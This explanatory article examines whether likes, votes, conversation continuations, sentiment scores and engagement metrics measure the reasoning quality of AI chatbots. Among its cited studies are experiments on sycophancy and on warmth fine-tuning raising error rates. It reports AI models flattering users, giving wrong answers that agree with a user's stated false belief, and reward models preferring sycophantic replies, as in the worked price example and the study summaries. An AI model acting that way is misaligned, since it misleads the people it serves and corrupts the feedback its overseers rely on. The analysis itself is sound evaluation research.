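# User Sentiment, Likes and Engagement as Measures of AI Reasoning Quality

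## What user signals record and what they are taken to show

A user signal is any recorded reaction to an AI answer, such as a like, a vote between two answers, a reply or a return visit the next day. Companies that run AI chat products often turn these signals into rates and averages to score their products and compare models, and they sometimes train models on the signals. Some teams also treat a high score as evidence that the answers are accurate or well reasoned. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because people like answers for many reasons besides correctness.

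Suppose a shop owner raises her prices by 20 percent in spring, cuts them by 20 percent in autumn, and asks a chatbot whether they are back where they started. The chatbot tells her she has a great head for business and that the two changes cancel out. She presses the thumbs-up button and types "Perfect, thank you so much!" The answer is wrong, because a price of 100 would rise to 120 and then fall to 96. Yet everything the company logs about the exchange is favourable, and the log accurately records her enjoyment. It contains a like, a quick and happy reply, and a cheerfully worded answer.

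### Terms

Reasoning quality is whether an answer is correct and whether its stated steps, evidence and confidence support it. Grading this directly takes an answer key or a competent reader, so teams look for a proxy, something easier to measure that they use in its place. The shop owner's thumbs up is close to a direct measurement of whether she was pleased, but it is a proxy for whether the arithmetic was right. To find out how good a proxy is, someone has to compare it with a reference score, which is a direct grade of reasoning quality on the same answers.

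Tone is how warm, positive and agreeable an answer is, apart from what it claims. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that make the answer less accurate or the advice worse. The reply about prices is a minor example of sycophancy.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a number, called the reward, and making outputs with high rewards more likely. Users cannot rate every output during training, so teams build a reward model that learns to predict ratings or reactions, and they use its predictions to select answers or train another model. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people use it as a target. It applies here because a team can track a thumbs-up rate for months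 as a statistic and then start training on it.

### Buttons, emojis and votes

Explicit feedback is a signal that a user gives deliberately as a judgement. With thumbs up and down, the system logs the press of a button beside one answer. The thumbs-up rate depends on the denominator. If 1,000 answers get 30 thumbs up, 10 thumbs down and 960 with no press, the rate is 3 percent of answers or 75 percent of presses.

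Teams often treat a thumbs up as a sign that the response was accurate. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they list a thumbs up as a sign of a "helpful or accurate response". When they later analysed the data, they found several other causes. Users tended to skip the button when the model asked a clarifying question and to press it once they had a concrete answer, so a model that predicted presses favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. Presses clustered at the end of conversations, where people say thank you and good night. The ratio of positive to negative presses varied with the type of task, such as romantic role-play or image generation, and satisfaction with an earlier turn carried over to the latest one. Meta's product is for entertainment, and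 a coding assistant would have a different mix of causes, but none of these causes is specific to chatting with characters.

A press can also become a number for answers that no user has seen. For most of the signals they tried, Nie and colleagues trained a classifier that takes in the conversation and a candidate answer and puts out a probability that the signal will occur, which they write as p(thumb up) and so on. Training minimises the loss

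$$L = -\left[\,s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where *s* is 1 if the user pressed the button and 0 if not. If the user pressed and the classifier had put the probability at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; had it put the probability at 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3. Note what falls under *s* = 0. A user who disliked the answer and a user who never bothers with buttons look the same to this formula, and a separate classifier for thumbs down only partly repairs that.

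Meta logs a "love" emoji reaction to the latest response and treats it as strong approval of an answer that moved the user. Users can also react this way because of a joke, good news in the answer, or fondness for the character. These are all legitimate successes for a product meant to be good company, but they have little to do with whether a claim was true.

In a side-by-side vote, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one or declares a tie. The usual summary is a win rate, and here too the convention matters. If model A wins 50 comparisons, loses 38 and ties 12, its win rate is 50 percent of all comparisons, 57 percent if one drops the ties, or +12 if one subtracts losses from wins. To rank many models or to train a reward model, teams commonly fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that A beats B at

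$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent.

Votes have an advantage over thumbs because the same person compares two answers to the same question, so the person's mood and the difficulty of the task cannot favour either answer. Length, formatting, emojis and agreement with the voter's opinions can still influence the vote. Nie and colleagues filtered their comparison pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to reward those features. Votes also depend on what voters are asked to judge. Meta's annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so a model fitted to their votes predicts how engaging an answer is. Single votes are also noisy. When three annotators judged each pair, training barely changed a reward model's agreement with one annotator picked at random,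 which stayed at 59 to 60 percent, but raised its accuracy from about 67 to 71 percent on pairs where all three agreed.

A voter who believes that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut cancel out may well vote for the answer that makes the same mistake.

### What the user does next

Most users don't press a feedback button, so teams also infer feedback from behaviour, which is called implicit feedback. The simplest signal is whether the user continues the chat. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used public chat logs from BlenderBot, an experimental social chatbot from Meta. They scored each of the bot's messages 1 if the user sent another message and 0 otherwise. Meta's later production system counts a continuation only if it comes within 10 minutes. People continue because an answer pleased them, but also because it was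 incomplete, because they did not understand it, or because they want to argue. They also stop when their question has been settled. If the shop owner had received the right figure and closed the window, the answer would have scored 0.

The evidence on chat length is mixed even for casual conversation. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) compared the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated conversations on a research platform and found that people talked longer and used more words in the highest-rated ones. Many people in the lowest-rated conversations left soon after writing something negative. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) sorted individual bot replies by user votes and found that conversation length was no higher for the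 upvoted replies. Both findings can be right, since the first is about whole conversations and the second about single replies, but the second is more relevant to using length to score single answers. Both studies also looked at casual conversation, where people are mostly there to chat, whereas for someone trying to get a spreadsheet to work, a long chat may well be a bad outcome.

The length of the user's next message is a similar signal. Pang and colleagues gave a bot message a 1 if the user's next message reached a minimum length, trying thresholds of 5 and 20 words, on the crude intuition that people who are enjoying themselves write more. They conceded that a long message might be an angry complaint about the bot. In technical work, a user whose code has just failed can also pass both thresholds by pasting in a 400-word error log.

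### Sentiment, the user's and the answer's

A sentiment score is a classifier's label or number for how positive or negative a text is. In a chat, the classifier can be run on the user's next message or on the model's answer, and a dashboard's "sentiment" score is close to useless unless it is labeled as one or the other. The sentiment of the user's next message is a user signal because it records the user's reaction. The sentiment of the answer is a property of the model's wording. It measures part of the answer's tone and can be computed before anyone reads it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues computed the two separately. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues treated "user sentiment" and "bot sentiment" as distinct rewards and found that a bot trained to sound positive drew more positive replies. The two scores can therefore rise together without any change in the substance of the bot's answers.

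Meta's team also tracked the percentage of responses that a language model judged positive in sentiment, to assess "overall emotional tone and helpfulness". This is a reasonable measure of tone, but a positive answer isn't necessarily helpful. "Great news, the two changes cancel out" would probably score as positive and "No, you are 4 percent down" as neutral or negative, but only the second would help anyone set a price.

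Pang and colleagues spell out every step of turning a user's reply into a label, which makes their rules a useful historical example. A classifier trained on tweets sorted the user's next message into positive, neutral or negative. Such classifiers did badly on very short messages, and Pang and colleagues also took short messages as a sign that the user did not want to engage, so all their sentiment rules required a reply of at least five words. The looser rule gives the bot's message a 1 if the reply is positive or neutral, and the stricter rule requires a positive reply. A third rule used a different classifier, with categories such as anger, fear and joy, and required "joy".

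The table shows the rules applied to replies the shop owner might have sent. The sentiment labels are assumptions about what a reasonable classifier would output.

| Chatbot's answer | Her next message | Words | Assumed sentiment | Replied | 5+ words | Positive or neutral, 5+ words | Positive, 5+ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Perfect, thank you so much!" | 5 | positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
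| Wrong | "Perfect, thanks!" | 2 | positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | "Hold on, 120 minus 20 percent is 96" | 8 | neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | "Ugh, so I have been undercharging since autumn" | 8 | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | (none) | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer gets full marks when the customer is grateful. The second row differs only in lacking three words of thanks, and it gets almost no marks. In the third row, the user has caught the mistake, but the chatbot's message is still classified as good under the looser rule. Both correct answers fail both sentiment rules.

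Pang and colleagues then trained a second classifier to predict these labels from the conversation and the bot's message alone, using labels drawn from 3.1 million bot messages and as many human ones. The user has not yet replied when the score is computed, so the final score, a number between 0 and 1, is a forecast of the user's reaction. A classifier for whether the reply would show anger or disgust reached only about 55 percent accuracy, and the team set that signal aside.

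Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used a continuous sentiment score instead of thresholds. They ran each user message through DeepMoji, a model that predicts which of 64 common emojis would go with a text. They gave each emoji a weight, positive for happy ones and negative for unhappy ones, then multiplied each weight by the emoji's predicted probability and added the results. If DeepMoji gave a message a 70 percent probability of a smile with weight 1 and a 30 percent probability of a frown with weight −1, the message's score would be 0.4. The researchers chose the weights themselves after watching how the model behaved on chat messages.

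Sentiment classifiers are now used on very large products. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study that used this method to assess satisfaction and found that by mid-2025 positive follow-up messages were more than four times as frequent as negative ones. The ratio was highest, at seven to one, for conversations about self-expression, and lowest for multimedia and technical help. The ratio alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT was worse at technical help or whether its failures there were easier to notice, since users can see whether code runs but have no similar test for a diary entry.

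It is also unclear which human judgements the classifier should match. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the same study, points out that the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 conversations and that human annotators hardly agreed with each other on interaction quality. Their kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.13, compared with 0.46 for the topic of a conversation. Random error of that size can average out over millions of messages, but a systematic bias, such as one in favour of users who are polite by habit, would not.

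### Return visits, breadth and depth

Return visits are the slowest of the common signals. A return is logged when the same account is active again on a later day, and the measure is the share of accounts that come back within a day, a week or a month. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success but keeps this one, because people who return must find the product "useful enough to come back to". This is a better argument than the one for chat length, since a person who got what she needed and left can still count as a success if she returns the next week. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, because their employer has a subscription, or because they have no alternative. People who were given a wrong answer may also keep returning until they discover the error.

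Engagement is how many people use a system, how often and how much. Meta's team split it into breadth and depth, with a formula for each:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}Y_{i,d}\qquad\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of users in the group and *D* is the set of periods in the test. $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user *i* engaged in period *d* and 0 if not. $S_i$ is the user's total engagement over the whole test, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged, and depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at least once. Suppose the periods are the seven days of a week, total engagement is the number of messages sent, and there are five users.

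| User | Active days | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 70 |
| B | 3 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 36 |

The five users were active on 14 of 35 possible user-days, so breadth is 14/35 = 0.40. Four of them sent a total of 120 messages, so depth is 120/4 = 30.

Suppose user C tries the product, dislikes it before sending anything, and stays away. Breadth falls to 13/35, or 0.37, but depth rises 31 percent, to 118/3, or about 39, because C is no longer counted. This can happen even in a properly randomised test, because the new model affects which users remain in the denominator, and it is a good reason never to report depth alone. Suppose instead that user B needed 12 messages because the first answer to his question was wrong, and a better model would have settled the matter in 4. With the better model, breadth stays at 0.40 if he is active on the same days, but depth drops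 7 percent, from 30 to 28.

In practice Meta compares two groups. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to 10 percent of traffic and the current one to another 10 percent, measured both for a week, and reported the lift:

$$\text{lift} = 100\times\left(\frac{\text{test}}{\text{control}}-1\right)$$

A depth of 33 compared with 30 is a lift of 10 percent. Because lift is a ratio of two estimates, its margin of error was computed with Fieller's theorem, which allows the interval to be asymmetric. The random assignment supports the causal claim that the new model changed how much people used the product, but not the claim that they used it more because the answers were better reasoned.

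### Why teams use them anyway

Sentiment is used partly because it can label every reply in a log at almost no expense, whereas human graders must be paid. Rating buttons also cost little, but people rarely press them, while sentiment is present in every message. Jaques and colleagues told participants on their 2019 platform to vote on the bot's replies, but votes were still rarer than laughter, which was itself extremely rare.

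The second reason is that the signals come from actual users with their own questions. Pang and colleagues, writing about implicit feedback, argued that a product's current users are the best available sample of its future users, and that they may not want to rate anything. A panel of graders working through set prompts can miss what users care about.

Another argument for using likes is that some tasks have no answer key. Nie and colleagues contrast assistants built for useful work, which have standard benchmarks and rewards that a program can verify, with social chatbots, whose objectives are ambiguous and subjective. A condolence letter or a bedtime story has no correct answer, and how the reader feels is a large part of what one wants to know. The argument is much weaker for reasoning, because many reasoning tasks have checkable answers, and for those a like is a poor substitute for checking.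 Where there is no answer key, likes are convenient but not necessarily informative. A team can test its signal on questions with known answers and hope the result carries over to the rest, which is reasonable if the team runs that test.

### Dialogue research around 2019

Many of these measures come from research on small-talk bots, where the automatic scores of the time compared a bot's sentence with a stored one and matched human opinion badly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead combined sentiment, laughter, word counts, question-asking and similarity of meaning into one score, using linear regression to find the weights that best predicted human quality ratings. They then had each bot talk to itself and computed the score on those conversations. The score, averaged per bot, correlated with human ratings at above 0.7, while earlier metrics stayed below 0.5.

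Other researchers turned the reactions into rewards. In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict how the user would feel about a reply, and rewarded the bot for replies predicted to make the user happy. Jaques and colleagues worked from logged conversations and used seven weighted rewards. About 70 percent of the weight went to the user's sentiment, its improvement over the conversation, laughter, words typed and conversation length. The rest went to asking questions and staying close in meaning to what the user had said. Some of the measures were rough. Laughter was measured by counting the string "ha" in the user's message, which would also count "what" and "that" if the match was as literal as the description. For conversation length, the *n*th message in a chat of *N* turns received a reward of $\gamma^{N-n}N$. With their training discount of γ = 0.5 and eight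 turns, the seventh message earned 4 and the fifth earned 1, so most of the credit went to the messages nearest the end.

Neither that reward nor the human ratings, which covered quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, depended on whether the bot's statements were true. This was a sensible choice for bots that had learned to talk from film scripts and Reddit threads, and the researchers made no claim about reasoning. Jaques and colleagues found that the model which drew the most words and the highest total reward from users in its best conversations had lower quality ratings than some other models. They concluded that the rewards were an imperfect proxy for human judgement of quality. Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended their combined score for judging finished bots, and advised precautions for anyone optimising it directly.

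## How a pleasing tone and sound reasoning come apart

The shop owner could have checked the answer about her prices with a pocket calculator. Many questions people ask chatbots are harder to check, which is often why they ask. They still press the button or cast the vote, so they have to base their rating on something other than a check of the answer.

Tone can make scores a less reliable measure of reasoning in two ways. Raters can give an agreeable, long or confident answer a higher score even though its reasoning is no better. Training a model to have a more pleasing tone can also make it give more wrong answers. These problems need different tests, because more careful raters would not fix a model that has started to get medical questions wrong.

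### What people rate when they cannot check

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called the rater's mistake attribute substitution. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), they distinguish the target attribute, which a person means to assess, from a heuristic attribute, a related property that comes to mind more easily. The person assesses the heuristic attribute and reports the result as a judgement of the target, usually without noticing. This is likely when the target is hard to assess, a related attribute is easy to assess, and the person's slower, more critical thinking doesn't correct the substitution. Kahneman and Frederick cite a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66,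 because the students had an easy stand-in for happiness.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't judge the pharmacology, but he can tell at once whether the answer reads smoothly, sounds confident and agrees with what he already thought. Using these cues is reasonable, since a person who explains a subject fluently often knows it. But fluency is a weaker sign of knowledge in language models, which write fluently about almost everything, including things they get wrong.

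A related error is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their separate traits. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were far too closely correlated. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a foreign accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. They denied that their liking for him had influenced these ratings. A company that adds a separate "accuracy" question beside the thumbs-up button may therefore not get a separate judgement of accuracy.

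### Agreement

*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues, examined existing data in which people had chosen between AI answers, and found that they were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models trained on people's choices sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

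Later experiments measured the size of the effect on ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants did not know the forum's verdict. Some read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and others read a reply that agreed with the forum. GPT-4o wrote the critical replies too, using the forum's arguments but keeping the style of its supportive replies (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The two kinds of reply therefore differed mainly in their conclusions.

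In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated rise in each rating when the AI took the participant's side, with 95 percent intervals for quality. Participants rated quality and likelihood of return from 1 to 7, and performance trust, which is confidence that the system is capable and reliable, from 0 to 7.

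| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality | Performance trust | Likelihood of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, style varied | 804 | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.47 | +0.83 |
| Written dilemma, stated author varied | 801 | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about own conflict | 800 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +0.43 | +0.61 |

Rated quality rose by about 9 to 15 percent. The trust column is more relevant to reasoning because participants were in effect rating the system's competence, and they rated it higher when the system agreed with them. They also called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

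In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had written the identical text. Participants who were told a person wrote it rated its quality 0.64 points higher, a difference about as large as the effect of the verdict in the first experiment. Changing only the label should not affect a measure of reasoning.

The first experiment also varied style. Some replies were neutral and machine-like, and others made the same points in the informal tone of a close friend. The friendly style had no significant effect on rated quality. This doesn't rule out a small effect, and a different kind of warmth might have had a larger effect, but the result suggests that people rewarded being told they were right. Removing greetings and emojis from answers before collecting ratings may therefore leave the larger bias in place.

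These experiments are limited as evidence about reasoning because questions about who behaved badly have no established correct answers. In the written experiments, "wrong" means that a Reddit forum disagreed. In the live chats, nobody had judged the conflicts, and the critical chatbot was instructed to find fault regardless of what the participant said. Some participants may have given it a low rating because its criticism was in fact unfair. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. The results show that people rate approval higher than disapproval, but not how often they prefer a false statement to a true one.

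Giving users time to reconsider their ratings may not help much. Participants who had chatted with the agreeable version rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than those who had chatted with the critical one, and people who have become surer of a view have less reason to lower their rating of the answer that supported it.

### Length and confidence

Questions with answer keys allow a cleaner test. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models varied widely in confidence,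 so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Each participant saw 40 questions, and most participants had little specialist knowledge.

In the first experiment, participants saw the explanations the models gave by default and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants averaged between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

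In the second experiment, 179 people saw replies worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and replies with only the answer and the level of certainty had 9. Every version gave the same answer to a given question, so the extra words could not make the answer more accurate.

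Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident when given a long explanation than a short one, and more confident with a short one than with none. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and above 100 for short against none. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a product team can't use them to predict how many points of confidence another 80 words would add.

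Long explanations gave readers more to check but did not make them better at spotting wrong answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there was no real difference. The extra words raised confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike. This tendency to trust longer explanations also matters for public rankings built on votes.

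Expressed certainty also had a strong effect on trust. People trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted both more than "I am not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for each step. When the researchers looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence tracked accuracy better and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Confident wording is therefore a useful cue when it reflects the evidence, but it biases people's judgment when a model sounds sure about everything.

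Steyvers and colleagues asked people for a probability, which takes more care than clicking a thumbs-up button, so ordinary ratings probably reflect correctness no better for the same kind of question. The models they tested are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on material like this. But the finding about length concerns readers, and there's no obvious reason for readers to have changed. It applies to people who cannot check the answer, whereas a programmer who runs the suggested code has much better evidence than the length of the explanation.

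People may like a wrong answer because they don't notice it is wrong, or they may notice and still prefer agreement. Neither experiment separates these two reasons, but one registered in May 2026 could. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), each participant answers 30 multiple-choice questions and then sees an AI answer that either agrees or disagrees with theirs and is either correct or incorrect. Participants rate the AI answers before and after a revelation, presumably of the right answer. If agreeable wrong answers score well only before the revelation, the raters lacked information, and a product could help by showing them sources or test results. If those answers still score well afterwards, such aids won't fix the ratings.

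### Managers make a similar mistake

People who read ratings on a dashboard can substitute one thing for another as easily as the people who give the ratings. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation, the tendency of managers to lose sight of what a measure stands for and act as though the measure were the thing itself. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track survey scores, and its managers eventually work on raising the scores while believing they are working on loyalty.

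In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in experiments that paying people according to a single measure of a strategy encouraged surrogation, which is mistaking a measure for the goal, and that paying them according to several measures reduced it. Any one measure is harder to mistake for the goal when people see several imperfect ones. In a 2013 paper, they found that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation.

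Unlike Goodhart's law, surrogation is a mistake about what a measure means, and a manager can make it before anyone has optimised anything. An AI team might start with a chart called "thumbs-up share", rename it "answer quality" for a presentation, and a few months later reject a more accurate model because its "quality" is 2 percent lower. The team would have made this mistake without anyone gaming or misreporting the number. These experiments suggest a remedy that takes little effort: keeping the literal name of the signal on the chart, putting a direct grade of reasoning next to it, and not tying anyone's bonus to the signal alone.

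### The Oxford warmth study

So far the answers have stayed the same while the ratings changed. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether changing the tone can also change the answers.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 model responses and were balanced across factual, creative, technical, advice and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite every response in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts the same. After comparing 50 of the rewrites with the originals, they taught the warmer style to Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce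 example responses.

They checked that the training worked with an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to compare how likely a text is after an opening such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after one such as "The stranger said". In simplified form, the score for a text *x* is

$$W(x)=\log P(x\mid \text{warm opening})-\log P(x\mid \text{cold opening})$$

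A text that is twice as likely after the warm opening scores log 2, or about 0.69. The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from that point. Human raters also found the new versions warmer.

The researchers then tested the original and warm versions of each model on four sets of questions with known answers. They used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MedQA (medical exam questions), and all 125 from a set on conspiracy theories and disinformation. They reworded the MedQA questions as questions about a relative. The models answered in ordinary prose. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements.

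Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The plain average is 6.8 points, and a logistic regression that controls for differences between tasks and models put the average rise at 7.43. The original models had been wrong between 4 and 35 percent of the time depending on the task, and errors grew by about 60 percent on average relative to those rates. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's project page (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack answer that it is a hoax, while a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

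The researchers next added a sentence or two to each question. These additions expressed a feeling, described the user's relationship with the model, said how much was at stake, or stated a wrong answer as the user's own belief. The table gives the difference in error rate between the warm and original models under each condition.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
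|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the model (average) | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60 percent, while anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own. The comparison for wrong beliefs is well designed because every model also answered the same questions without the added belief, so it counts only answers that changed when the user stated a wrong belief. The original models also gave in to users, but less often than the warm ones. A sad user with a wrong belief is therefore the most likely to get a wrong answer from a warm model, and the experiments on agreement suggest that this user may be quite likely to rate it well.

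### Seven points or thirty

The abstract of the Nature article reports that errors rose by "+10 to +30 percentage points", a range that lies entirely above the average of 7.43. Ibrahim and colleagues do not say which comparisons the range covers, but their statistics show roughly how both figures can be right.

The regression coefficient for warmth training is 0.4266. In a logistic regression, this means that training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{0.4266}$, or about 1.53. The same multiplier adds different numbers of points depending on how often the original model was wrong:

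| Original error rate | Error rate after multiplying the odds by 1.53 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 2 |
| 20% | 28% | 8 |
| 35% | 45% | 10 |

A uniform effect of this size can add at most about 10.6 points, when the original model is wrong about 45 percent of the time. So the average effect reaches the bottom of the headline range only on hard questions. Increases near 30 points must come from particular models on particular kinds of message. The study's plots by model are consistent with this. In the plot of changes across kinds of message, the scale extends to about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen-32b, and results for single tasks vary more than these averages.

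For most purposes, the figure to quote is 7 percentage points, or about 12 for users who are sad or who state a wrong belief. The 30-point figure describes the worst cases. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say in a press release that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which could mean percentage points or a relative drop. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, the drop is 30 points but a third in relative terms, and errors quadruple.

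Older figures are also in circulation. In the preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) compared the 11.9-point gap for sad users with a baseline of 6.8 and wrote that the gap had nearly doubled. The published version uses a baseline of 7.43 for the same comparison.

### Was it really the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so the researchers ran several checks. They first tested the warm models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Four of the five models therefore did worse on the four question sets without becoming less capable in general.

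The flat scores on MMLU and GSM8K matter to anyone who approves releases, because a team that changed its model's personality and reran only those two tests would usually have seen no problem. The researchers leave open why these tests missed it. TriviaQA also tests general knowledge, as MMLU does, so the subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The answer format may also matter. MMLU requires a choice between options and GSM8K requires a number, while the other tests allow open-ended answers, where a warm style may have more room to affect the response.

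Adjusting for answer length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Length was another possible cause because the warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors.

In the most informative control, the researchers had the responses in the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. They also had lower error rates than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions. So fine-tuning on rewritten chats doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

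The control does not rule out that GPT-4o lost more content when it made responses warmer than when it made them colder, perhaps by dropping a caveat to make room for sympathy. A model trained on such text would learn to leave out caveats as well as to sound kind. The researchers had told GPT-4o to keep the facts, but 50 messages out of 3,667 is a small sample, and they acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may differ in more than warmth. The distinction may not matter much to a product team, which would get the same side effects if it asked a model to rewrite its training data in a friendlier voice.

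The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, instead of training the model to be warm. This also raised errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently than training did. When users expressed wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

### What the study leaves open

Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate warm text. They did not train them on likes, votes or engagement, and no users chose between the warm and original answers. To conclude from this study that training on likes makes a model less accurate, one must assume that likes reward warmth and that a model trained on likes becomes warm in the same damaging way. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues only partly support the first assumption, since people gave higher ratings for agreement but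 not detectably higher ones for a friendly style. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, makes the link more plausible but does not isolate warmth as the cause.

The study doesn't show that every warm model must be less accurate, a limitation stated in the paper. The five models date from 2024. Large developers use more elaborate training than one round of imitation, and they can reward accuracy along with warmth or include examples of kind but firm disagreement. Messages that combine personal distress with a factual question may also be rare in practice. But the training conversations were ordinary, and companies building companion apps may train on far more emotional material.

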